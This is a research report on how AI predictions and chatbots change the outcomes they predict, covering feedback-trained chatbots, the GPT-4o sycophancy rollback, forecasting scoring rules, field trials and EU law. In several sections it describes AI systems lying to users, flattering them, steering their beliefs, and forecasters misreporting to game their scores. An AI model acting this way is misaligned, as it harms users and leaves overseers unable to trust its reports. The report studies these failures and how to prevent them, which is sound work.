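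Adding standard safety data, even as 75% of the training set, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement, though it improved the chatbot's results on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather.

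Similar behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models. However, all of these models are small and date from 2024, and the users were simulated. Later work suggests simulated users can be a fair substitute for people. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that models trained to write product descriptions for simulated customers also became better at persuading real people to buy.

Evidence from chatbots in real use shows a similar but milder tendency. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will react to an answer with "Love". Over ten updates of the chatbot, the model's predictions correlated closely with the real rates (0.95). But used alone, the model would mostly have rewarded a positive tone, so it could still be a poor guide to whether the answers were good.

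*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of another chatbot in public use, concludes that predicted user ratings are unsuitable as a direct training target. People often gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot ended a conversation by thanking them or wishing them good night, so the ratings rewarded flattery. People also seldom rated useful clarifying questions, so the ratings favoured long answers over questions. The developers now use the predictions only to help rank candidate answers.

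*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions were rated more favourably than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user's values or actions had been distorted, which suggests that some people came to regret it. But ratings were still above average when a user's beliefs had been distorted, perhaps because those users did not know their beliefs were false. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. None of this newer work shows a chatbot in public use singling out vulnerable people.

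### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had made several changes at once, including adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward in training. Its early assessment was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

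Before the release, the company's automated tests generally looked good, including the tests of behaviour. A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. No test used in the launch decision measured sycophancy.

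OpenAI therefore chose good measurements over a vague human objection and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test may well have measured approval correctly. The mistake was to treat approval as proof that the model was good for people. The testers noticed something that didn't show up in the measurements by judging the system as a whole rather than correcting single answers. But this is one case, and it is public because the release went wrong, so it can't show how often testers have similar doubts about an update that turns out to be fine.

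OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block future releases on the basis of human judgement even when A/B tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction should help with flattery that people later regret, but it could make steering worse when the change in people lasts. In the news app example, the angry version scores higher than the calm one over the month, despite scoring lower on the first day.

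*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes predicting several kinds of user behaviour over different periods instead of a single reaction. Developers can then see which behaviours are raising the score and penalise any they consider unhealthy, though they still have to make that judgement themselves.

### Scoring rules for honest forecasts

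Forecasters face a simpler version of the same incentive, and it can reward much more than the slight exaggeration in the coin example. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a run on a bank. Readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI publishes a chance of p, the actual chance is

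p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts, which come true once published, are 10%, 60% and 90%. Here is how they score against an announcement that a run is certain:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The announcement of a certain run gets the best score of any forecast, and it nearly always destroys the bank.

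Other standard scoring rules have the same fault. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which only one forecast would come true but a different one scores better. In their simulation of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was, on average, a straight-line distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as one likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect outcomes. But the stakes become absurd: a human expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. If more than one forecast would be honest, an honest forecaster might still prefer one of them, such as 90% over 10% in the bank example. With three or more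 outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee forecasts arbitrarily close to honesty. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate for yes-or-no questions, in a model that includes audits.

Another approach is to ask for a separate forecast for each possible decision. Suppose a doctor must choose between drug A, which cures 50% of patients, and drug B, which cures 25%. If the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of drug, publishing it changes neither cure rate. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that under this condition each separate forecast has a single correct value, even when no overall forecast could come true.

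The forecaster can still improve its score by misreporting. If it reports both rates accurately, the doctor chooses drug A and the expected squared error is 0.25. If it reports that drug A cures only 20%, the doctor chooses drug B and the error falls to about 0.19, because drug B usually fails and its outcome is easier to predict. The false rate doesn't increase the forecaster's error because nobody takes drug A, so the outcome that would expose the mistake is never recorded, as with the bank's refused applicants.

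Boeken and colleagues suggest two solutions. The first is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the patient does, with a bonus for accuracy too small to make the worse drug worth recommending. The hospital must then put a value on each outcome and know the smallest possible difference in value between the drugs. The second is to remove the part of the error that comes from chance, so that predictable outcomes bring no advantage. This requires at least two cases for each drug actually used. It also does not ensure a good outcome, since in the loan default example it would favour the harmful forecast of 50%.

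Hudson's solution uses two forecasters and scores each on how much better it does than the other. Steering the doctor towards an easy question then brings no advantage, because it helps both equally. Suppose one forecaster honestly says that drug A cures 50% of patients, the other lies and says 20%, and the doctor acts on the more hopeful forecast for each drug. The doctor still chooses drug A, and the liar's expected error is 0.34, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecaster.

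Hudson also proved that, under a condition that treats all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring works, so honesty is unlikely to arise by accident. In a small simulation with eight possible actions, zero-sum training prevented manipulation and could also remove it from models that had already learned it. But the proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. If both made the same mistake and underrated drug A, neither would correct the other. This is a practical concern because current language models often make similar forecasting errors.

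### Hiding the forecast

A forecast that nobody sees cannot change anything, but it is also useless. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes occasionally hiding a forecast from everyone, at random, and having an automatic system score it against what happens. Published forecasts are not scored, so the forecaster has no reason to use them to influence people.

In their experiment, a small network predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 without a forecast made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. During training, the error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because the network was learning to predict what profits would be if no forecast were published.

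Decision-makers often need to know this. The nurse in the invented hospital, for example, wants to know how likely a patient is to deteriorate without extra monitoring. To find out, the hospital could hide the model's warnings for 5% of its 200 high-risk patients, but then ten patients a year would miss the closer monitoring. Four of them would deteriorate, and monitoring would have prevented two of those cases. Hiding forecasts of company profits is much easier to justify.

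The method also fails if people get a replacement for the hidden forecast. If a second model supplies one whenever the first model's forecast is hidden, the first model learns to predict what happens when people act on the second model's forecast.

### Removing the incentive to change people

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every round, so that it would not benefit from changes it had made. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its ordinary level in most of the simple tests, but did not work well in the news simulation.

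Carroll and colleagues directly penalised changes in users' tastes. They trained a model on users' past choices to predict how their tastes would develop under a new recommender. They then rewarded the recommender for content that users would enjoy given their current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the app had shown them random content.

In a simulation with known tastes, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement but −0.08 when judged by users' original tastes. With the penalty, it scored 5.28 on engagement and 6.21 by original tastes. The combined score on all three measures rose from 6.33 to 16.05, but the researchers had trained the recommender to raise that score. The loss of about 30% of engagement is more informative, because a company would have to accept a similar loss.

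The penalty also depends on how accurate the underlying user model is. When the researchers trained the unpenalised recommender on simulated users, their user model estimated its combined score at 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The user model still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but it badly underestimated how much harm the unpenalised one did. With real people, nobody could check the estimate against their true tastes.

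Penalising all change would also discourage good changes, such as discovering a love of jazz. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) tries to avoid this by removing the reward for using people as a means to an end, without rewarding the system for keeping them the same. In its example, a person blocks a short path, and a robot could push them into a river to get past. Under the new objective, the robot gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long way round. If the person is already in the river, the robot can still take the short path. The designer has to specify in advance what the system must not exploit, which is much easier for a person's position than for their tastes.

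*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each one either risks allowing influence that people would not want or is too cautious to be practical.

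## How to measure performance after adoption

To calculate a system's decision value, an institution needs the average outcome when the system covers everyone it is meant for and the average outcome under the stated alternative. It cannot observe both for the same people at the same time, so whatever method it uses, it has to estimate one of them indirectly.

Suppose a system covers a share s of the population. T(s) is the average outcome among the people it covers, and U(s) is the average among everybody else. The institution wants to know T(1) − U(0), the difference between covering everybody and covering nobody, but a pilot measures T(s) − U(s) for some small s. In the navigation example, the pilot with ten drivers showed a saving of 19 minutes, but full adoption added 25 minutes to each motorway driver's trip.

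### Randomised trials

The simplest trial uses a lottery to decide whether the system covers each person. With enough people, the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways that nobody recorded, so a clear difference in outcomes very likely comes from the system. The trial needs an outcome that staff record the same way for both groups.

A trial can mislead when one group affects the other. If flagged patients take the beds with closer monitoring, patients in the comparison group lose them. Suppose this prevents ten deteriorations in the first group and causes ten in the second. The trial then shows a gap of 20, although the hospital's total is unchanged. A trial can also understate the benefit, because doctors who learn from the warnings may treat the comparison patients better too. And a trial tests a system only as staff use it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in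 Social Systems* describes a large pilot in which randomly selected employment caseworkers saw a tool's recommendations and largely ignored them.

Randomising whole hospitals, schools or towns avoids most of these problems, because competition for beds and learning among colleagues happen inside each unit. But the trial must be much larger, because patients in one hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient there adds less information. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as one that randomises patients individually. If 20 hospitals enrol 1,000 patients each and ρ is only 0.01, the 20,000 patients provide about as much information as 1,800 randomised individually.

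Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials for intensive care but warn that they can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A shorter trial may end before the outcome that matters can be measured. In 2014 the US Department of Education randomly assigned about half of 73 schools to adopt an early warning system for students at risk of dropping out. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent, but suspensions and low grades had not changed, and it was too early to count graduates.

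Whole towns are too small a unit for effects that cross their borders, such as changes in a national credit market. Where effects stay within each town, an institution can also vary the share of users at random, covering nobody in some towns, a quarter or half of the people in others, and everybody in the rest. This gives T(s) and U(s) at several values of s. In a town where 450 of the 900 motorway drivers follow the app, those 450 take 42.5 minutes and the other motorway drivers take 25, so the danger is visible well before full adoption. The design needs many separate towns, and it can miss an effect that appears only when nearly everyone has joined.

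### The Wisconsin dropout warnings

Without a trial, a fixed cut-off can sometimes replace random assignment. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical, but staff treat them differently, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the treatment. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs a cut-off that nobody can manipulate, no other rule that takes effect there, and many people close to it.

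*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applies this design to a system that Wisconsin launched in 2012. Every year, the system estimates the chance that each public-school student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. It uses more than 40 facts, including test scores, absences and family income, and gives each student a low, moderate or high risk label. School counsellors use the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

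The researchers had predictions and graduation records for about 215,000 eighth-graders:

| Risk label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Estimated effect of this label instead of the one above (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 83% | 97% | |
| Moderate | 6% | 83% | +2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1) |
| High | 11% | just under 70% | +4.8 points (−2.0 to 11.6) |

The labels clearly sorted students by risk, with an AUC of 0.80 for the scores, but it is much less clear whether they helped anyone. The cutoff for the high-risk label is a predicted chance of graduating of about 75.5%. The researchers estimated the jump in graduation at that cutoff using the 1,888 students within one percentage point of it, in districts that logged on to the system. Their best estimate, 4.8 points, would be a large benefit, about the same as moving from a school at the 35th percentile for graduation to one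 at the 85th. But the interval also includes no effect and slight harm. When they widened the band to two points on either side, which brought in 3,461 students, the estimate fell to 2.4.

More data would help, but halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many students, and several years of statewide records included fewer than 2,000 in the narrow band.

The system's accuracy measured how well it identified students who were likely to drop out, not whether counsellors could keep them in school. If the counsellors' help had worked perfectly, students labelled high-risk would have graduated as often as everyone else, and the labels would have seemed to have no predictive value.

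A more accurate list was not necessarily more useful either. Perdomo and colleagues built one model from all the available facts and another from facts about schools and districts only. Each model picked out the 11% of students it rated riskiest. In the full model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the other group, so the full model was better at finding future dropouts. But if help raises a student's chance of graduating on time by five percentage points, giving it to 11% of a year group of 65,000 produces about 360 more graduates whichever list the schools use. This assumes that the help works equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. The school-and-district list also misses struggling students in good schools, and it does well in Wisconsin partly because dropouts there are concentrated, with five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounting for a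 tenth of them.

The predictions were also badly calibrated. White students with scores of about 35% graduated about 80% of the time. This 45-point gap is far larger than any effect the study found, so most of it is probably error, whereas a similar gap in the hospital examples measured the benefit of acting on the prediction. Non-White students who graduated at the same 80% rate had scores of about 60%, so a counsellor starting with the lowest scores would have reached White students before equally at-risk non-White students.

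The cut-off design also has limitations. It measures the effect of a label only on students near the cut-off, who may respond differently from students with a 30% chance of graduating. It also compares one label with another, rather than comparing results with and without the system. If counsellors simply moved their time from moderate-risk to high-risk students, the graduation rate could jump at the cut-off even if no more students graduated statewide.

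Predictions can do more when they come with a defined programme of help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University in which advising guided by student data raised graduation by seven percentage points. The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

### A randomised trial in child protection

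*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers there meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigate about 30%. A model gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The model drew mainly on the family's past contact with child services and did not use the new allegation, which the team had just heard read aloud.

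From November 2020 to March 2022, the trial randomly assigned each household to a group whose scores were either shown to the team or hidden. A family that was reported again stayed in its original group. The trial covered 4,681 children, and the teams recorded the scores in at least 73% of the cases where they could see them.

The choice of outcome was the best part of the design. Grimon and Mills used hospital records from the whole state, starting 30 days after the report, and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs, into an index of harm. If they had used foster care, which the agency itself decides, the score could have seemed to grow more accurate just because workers believed it.

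Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool did nothing, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time (p = 0.068). The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). These results are encouraging, but the study needs repeating because they are close to the usual threshold for significance and the researchers had named the six outcomes in advance but not how to combine them. The 11% of children in the tool group whose scores were temporarily unavailable did no better than the control group, which supports the finding.

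Evaluators who measured agreement with the algorithm would have concluded that the tool had no influence. Teams investigated about as many children as before, and they were no more likely to investigate those with high scores. Yet the children they decided not to investigate came to less harm afterwards than the equivalent children in the control group, so the teams were choosing better. They also mentioned siblings, custody and recent events more often in their notes. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more time to think about the new allegation.

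The trial could not directly test whether the county would have done better by following the algorithm alone, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations whatever the family's history. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what might have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of control-group children with the highest scores. They used the recorded outcomes for children on whom the workers' decision matched the algorithm's ranking. For children whom only the workers chose to investigate, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. For children whom only the algorithm's ranking would have selected, they tried a range of possible benefits from investigating.

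Those assumptions favour the algorithm. Even so, teams with the tool did slightly better than the algorithm alone unless an investigation reduced harm by more than one standard deviation. That is about twice the difference in harm between children placed in foster care and other children. The teams' advantage was small enough to be due to chance. The algorithm alone would also have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm among them.

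A milder rule, under which teams must investigate every child with the top score, would probably have gained little. In the control group, top-scoring children whom teams did not investigate came to almost 0.6 standard deviations more harm than average. When teams could see the score, the difference was 0.1, so they were already catching most of the cases such a rule is meant to catch.

The calculation therefore gives no reason to remove the social workers, but it doesn't prove that they did better than the algorithm. The algorithm was also fairly weak, since it was trained on records from 2010 to 2014 and did not use the allegation itself. A current language model could process the allegation, but this trial can't show how well it would do.

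Because the same teams handled both groups, Grimon and Mills checked whether control children did worse on days when a larger share of the other cases came with scores. They found no sign of it, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

### Predicting outcomes under each treatment

An ordinary risk model predicts what will happen under whatever care patients usually get. Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that make a separate prediction for each treatment. For example, the invented hospital's model could predict that a patient has a 40% chance of deteriorating on the ordinary ward and a 20% chance with closer monitoring. If the nurses then monitor her and similar patients closely, and 20% of them deteriorate, the model's prediction was accurate and nobody counts the patients who stayed well as false alarms. The difference between the two predictions is also an estimate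 of how much closer monitoring would help her.

Both figures are hard to learn from old records, because staff had reasons for choosing whom to treat. In a hypothetical hospital, closer monitoring halves every patient's risk of deteriorating, from 60% to 30% for 100 very ill patients and from 20% to 10% for 100 others. Nurses monitor 90 of the very ill patients and 10 of the others. Of the 100 monitored patients, 28 deteriorate (27 very ill and 1 other), compared with 24 of the 100 unmonitored patients (6 very ill and 18 others), so monitoring looks harmful in the raw records.

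The solution is to divide each count by the chance that such a patient got that care, the same method that corrects for uneven police patrols. This gives 27/0.9 + 1/0.1 = 40 deteriorations in 200 for monitored patients and 6/0.1 + 18/0.9 = 80 in 200 for unmonitored patients, so the corrected figures again show monitoring halving the risk. But this works only if the files record how ill each patient was. If the nurses judged by how a patient looked and wrote nothing down, no calculation can undo the error, which is why Balcarcel and colleagues would prefer to train such models on randomised trials.

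### Learning from recorded predictions

A prediction can change the outcome it predicts, as when a forecast of default leads lenders to charge more interest, which can make default more likely. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) examines when an institution can measure this effect from its own records. The institution would record each prediction beside the outcome and train a second model on both the person's features and the prediction they received. It could then estimate how a different model would affect outcomes before deploying it.

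This usually fails if the first model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features. Suppose x is an applicant's level of debt on a scale from 0 to 1, the published prediction is 0.6x, and the true default rate is 0.2x plus half the prediction. The records will show a default rate of 0.5x, which would also be the result if predictions had no effect and debt alone produced a rate of 0.5x. If the lender then switches to a model that predicts 0.2x, the default rate will fall to 0.3x if predictions do affect defaults in this way, but stay at 0.5x if they don't affect them at all.

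Ignoring the problem adds error that is easy to calculate. When a prediction shifts the outcome by α times its own size, the squared error of a model fitted to the old records rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. If α is one half and the predictions differ by 20 percentage points, the increase is 0.25 × 0.04, or 0.01.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three ways out:

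- The institution adds a little random noise to its predictions, so that similar people get different ones. It can then learn the effect of any prediction within the range that the noise covers.
- The model gives out labels instead of continuous scores, which creates jumps like the one in Wisconsin. To apply the result away from the cut-off, the institution must assume that the effect of the label simply adds to the effect of the person's features.
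- The model is more complicated than the world it describes. If debt affects default in a straight line but the predictions follow a curve, any matching curve in the defaults must come from the predictions. This works only if the straight line is a correct assumption.

In simulations based on census data, adding recorded predictions to the second model made it worse at predicting outcomes under a new system when none of these conditions held, but preserved its accuracy when one did. The method also assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about, so it would miss how navigation advice to one driver affects others.

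Randomising is the safest of the three, but Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that regulation prevents lenders from setting interest rates at random. Storing the predictions is much easier, and none of this is possible without them. The Wisconsin researchers had stored predictions and tried the method as a second test. Adding the predictions raised their model's AUC from 0.862 to 0.863, which is no real difference. But the state's model changed only slightly from year to year, so the test had little variation to use.

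### When monitoring misleads

Most institutions instead track accuracy and set an alarm for when it falls. Like the heart-attack clinic's minimum AUC, such an alarm can lead them to withdraw a model that works. If the invented hospital suspended its model whenever fewer than 30% of the high-risk group deteriorated, closer monitoring would set off the alarm by preventing deterioration, while withholding treatment would not set it off.

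Retraining stops the alarm without showing whether the care behind the new records was good, and it can cause harm to continue, as it did for the hypothetical ECMO patients. Leaving a model unchanged is not safe either, because patients and treatments change. Balcarcel and colleagues found few established guidelines on when and how to update a model.

Hiding a random 5% of the warnings, as in the earlier example, would make the alarm much easier to interpret. If 40% of the patients with hidden warnings deteriorate but only 20% of the others do, the model is still right and the monitoring works. If the rate is 20% in both groups, the model now overstates the risk and the monitoring has no effect. With ten hidden warnings a year, though, the hospital would need about five years to tell these situations apart. Several hospitals could find out sooner by pooling their results.

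### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, covers feedback loops in "high-risk" systems that keep learning after sale. It requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs. This requirement does not cover a model that stays fixed, even if doctors' use of it changes which patients survive.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale to check that they still comply with the Act. In the original text, reproduced by SpringLex (2024), the monitoring must include interactions with other AI systems "where relevant". That could cover hospital models that spoil each other's data. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by the police, which may make feedback loops in predictive policing harder to detect.

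*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the EU AI Act. Suppliers must still have a monitoring system and a written plan, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. But the European Commission no longer has to impose a binding template for the plan, and must instead issue guidance by 2 September 2027.

Most of the high-risk rules do not apply yet. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, has them starting on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026. The monitoring duty may be an exception, though sources disagree. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement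 for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists it as in force for many product-based systems since 2 August 2026, which would mean it began two years before most of the requirements that suppliers are supposed to check.

Neither article expressly requires anyone to compare outcomes with what would have happened without the system. Medical research has a similar gap. Balcarcel and colleagues note that TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, includes no recommendation to report how acting on a model's predictions might change its performance.

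## Whether these effects defeat the accuracy case for removing human oversight

Performativity defeats the accuracy argument as a general case for removing human oversight, but leaves it largely intact for a few kinds of task. It does not show that people would do better. The argument starts from the claims that AI's measured accuracy on past cases is higher than humans' and that human intervention lowers it. Removing oversight follows from these claims only if accuracy on past cases carries over to general use and accuracy is what matters in choosing who decides. Performativity undermines both assumptions.

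Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) note that hospitals generally write a prediction model into their care protocols because it was accurate in validation studies.

Suppose a hospital has a model that did very well in a backtest and wants to stop doctors from overruling it. The backtest covers years in which doctors made the decisions, and outcomes change once the model controls treatment. Scores collected after the change may not reveal harm, because the model's AUC at the cancer centre rose while more patients died. If the model assigned treatment by a fixed rule, the hospital also couldn't observe how patients would have done on the other treatment. After removing its doctors' authority, the hospital could therefore harm its patients while reporting better figures every year.

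That is a good reason to reject a backtest as grounds for automation, but it doesn't show that the AI is worse than the doctors. Suppose the AI would choose the best treatment for 870 of every 1,000 patients and the doctors would for 800. The doctors would be the better choice only if the side effects of handing over every decision outweighed the benefit to those 70 additional patients, and a critic who thinks they would has to explain how. But a supporter can't get these figures from a backtest of predictions, because which treatment is best depends on what each treatment would do, and the backtest doesn't measure that.

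### Human decisions change outcomes too

Supporters of automation can reply that people's predictions also influence the outcomes they predict. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe the best-known evidence, a school experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported in 1968. The researchers gave pupils an intelligence test and told teachers that it identified children who were about to "bloom", but they had picked those children, about 20% of the pupils, at random. Eight months later, the chosen children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. Later reviewers have cautioned against overstating the size of such effects.

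The reply is correct, and it means that a backtest on old records can be biased against the AI and in favor of the people whose decisions helped to produce those records. When doctors withdraw life support from a comatose patient, a model that gave the patient a good chance of recovery will look wrong, even if the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

But the backtest still isn't good evidence. If both the doctors and the AI change outcomes, a fair test compares the outcomes under each, and old records show only what happened under the doctors. Teachers also have different expectations of the same child, so some of their mistakes cancel out and researchers can learn from the differences. Both benefits would be lost if every school used the same model, because it would give that child the same label everywhere.

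### Retraining and forecasts that come true

Developers can retrain a model whose accuracy has dropped, but Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the problem soon returns because the new model shifts the data again. In the meantime, a less than optimal model stays in use. Even when retraining eventually produces a stable model, that model can be harmful, as it was for the lending agency and the cancer centre. The correct forecasts those models made did not justify letting them make the decisions.

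A developer could instead work out in advance how people will react to a forecast, and publish the one that will come true. Zezulka and Genin argue in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* that this can make the forecast accurate at the expense of the people it is meant to help. Their example is based on a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. In the hospital records, patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used a model trained on these records to decide whom to send home would have sent home asthma patients who badly needed to stay.

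A forecast can come true and do harm, as these invented figures show. Of 100 pneumonia patients with asthma, 20 die if they all go home and 5 die if the hospital admits them all. Doctors admit nobody when the forecast risk of death is 5%, everybody when it is 20%, and a proportionate share for forecasts in between.

| Forecast risk of death | Patients admitted | Deaths | Error in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
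| 5% (from the old records) | 0 | 20 | 15 points too low |
| 12.5% | 50 | 12.5 on average | none |
| 20% | 100 | 5 | 15 points too high |

Only the forecast of 12.5% comes true, and it leads to 7.5 more deaths per hundred patients than the forecast of 20%. Zezulka and Genin object that anyone who aims only for forecasts that come true has no reason to see this as a failure.

They don't recommend exaggerating, either, because doctors who discovered it would stop trusting the forecasts. Like Balcarcel and colleagues, they would have the model give a separate figure for each option. Here that would be a 20% risk at home and a 5% risk in hospital, which makes the choice obvious. This could still go wrong if, for example, doctors became complacent about patients with a good forecast.

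### Tasks with a fixed answer

The best reply for supporters is that some tasks are barely performative. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued in 2015 that many policy decisions need only a good prediction, like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which has no effect on the rain. Reading a scan is similar, because it doesn't change whether a tumour is there. If a model does well on recent scans from the same kinds of patients, and biopsies have confirmed the answers, its backtest is strong evidence. The model can still fail for ordinary reasons, such as a new type of scanner.

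It is less clear how many decisions are like the umbrella. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) looked at systems that make decisions about people by predicting their futures. They found no case in which a prediction alone was enough to choose the best action, and they dispute Kleinberg's main example, whether to give a patient a new hip or knee. Reading a scan is a better example because it concerns the present. But someone then has to decide whether to operate, and finding more tumours helps patients only if treating those tumours is better than leaving them alone.

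Using a model can also corrupt the records that developers use to train and test its successors. Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, study this problem in tasks where the correct answer stays fixed. In medicine, for example, confirming every diagnosis independently would cost too much, so a company typically trains its model on doctors' diagnoses and scores it by how well it matches them. Once the doctors see the model's suggestions, their diagnoses partly reflect the model.

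Suppose a model reads 90% of scans correctly. Doctors review its answers and correct 30% of its mistakes, but wrongly overrule 10% of its correct answers. Their final diagnoses are right 84% of the time (90 + 3 − 9). If each new model learns to reproduce the doctors' final diagnoses exactly, the next model will be right 84% of the time, the one after that 80.4%, and later ones will fall towards 75%, even though each perfectly matches the diagnoses it learned from. If the doctors wrongly overruled only 2% of the correct answers, accuracy would instead rise towards 94%. A company that compares its models only with doctors' diagnoses can't tell whether accuracy is rising or falling.

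Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 participants ten puzzles each. Participants had to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, with suggestions from models of varying quality. They improved on the suggestions at many levels of model quality, and the researchers estimate that repeated retraining would settle at about 92% of the best possible value. But people sometimes submitted an answer worse than the suggestion, although the two were easy to compare, and paying them for better answers didn't help. The researchers could measure this because a computer can find the best answer to each puzzle.

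Removing the doctors would stop them from spoiling the model's correct answers, but it would also leave no one to correct its mistakes. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients. Either would help whether or not doctors review the model's answers.

### Training on decision value

Developers can also train a system to produce good outcomes instead of accurate predictions. In "decision-focused learning", for example, they adjust a model until the decisions based on it achieve a stated goal as well as possible. This can answer the objection that accurate models can still cause harm. But a supporter of removing oversight who gives this answer abandons the accuracy argument, because they concede that accuracy isn't what matters. They would then need evidence that the system's decisions lead to better outcomes, which good predictions of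 past cases don't provide.

Somebody also has to choose the goal. Zezulka and Genin imagine an employment office with 100 places on a training course. One system lists the 100 people the course would help most, and another lists the 100 with the worst prospects. Two caseworkers disagree about Wallace, who is only on the second list. Neither list shows how much the course would help him, or whether he only just missed a place on the first. If the caseworkers had predictions of his prospects with and without the course, they could at least agree on the facts, and they might find that their goals don't conflict. In an earlier study of Swiss records, Zezulka and Genin found that giving places to the people at highest risk would narrow the gap between women's and men's job prospects without raising overall unemployment, because the courses tended to help those people more.

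### The cost of waiting

If a system really is better, delaying its use while researchers set up a trial can lead to patient deaths. How much this matters depends on how confident the hospitals already are that the system is better.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system would prevent 100 deaths a year if every hospital used it, and a 20% chance that it would cause 100 extra deaths a year. Adopting it everywhere at once would prevent 60 deaths a year on average. A one-year trial in half of the hospitals would prevent only 30 in that year. But if the trial gives a clear answer, hospitals will keep the system only if it works, which would prevent 80 deaths a year on average from then on. Those 20 additional deaths prevented each year would make up for the trial year's shortfall of 30 within another year and a half. If the chance of benefit were 99%, the trial would prevent 49 fewer deaths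 on average than immediate adoption in its first year, and making up the difference would take 49 years.

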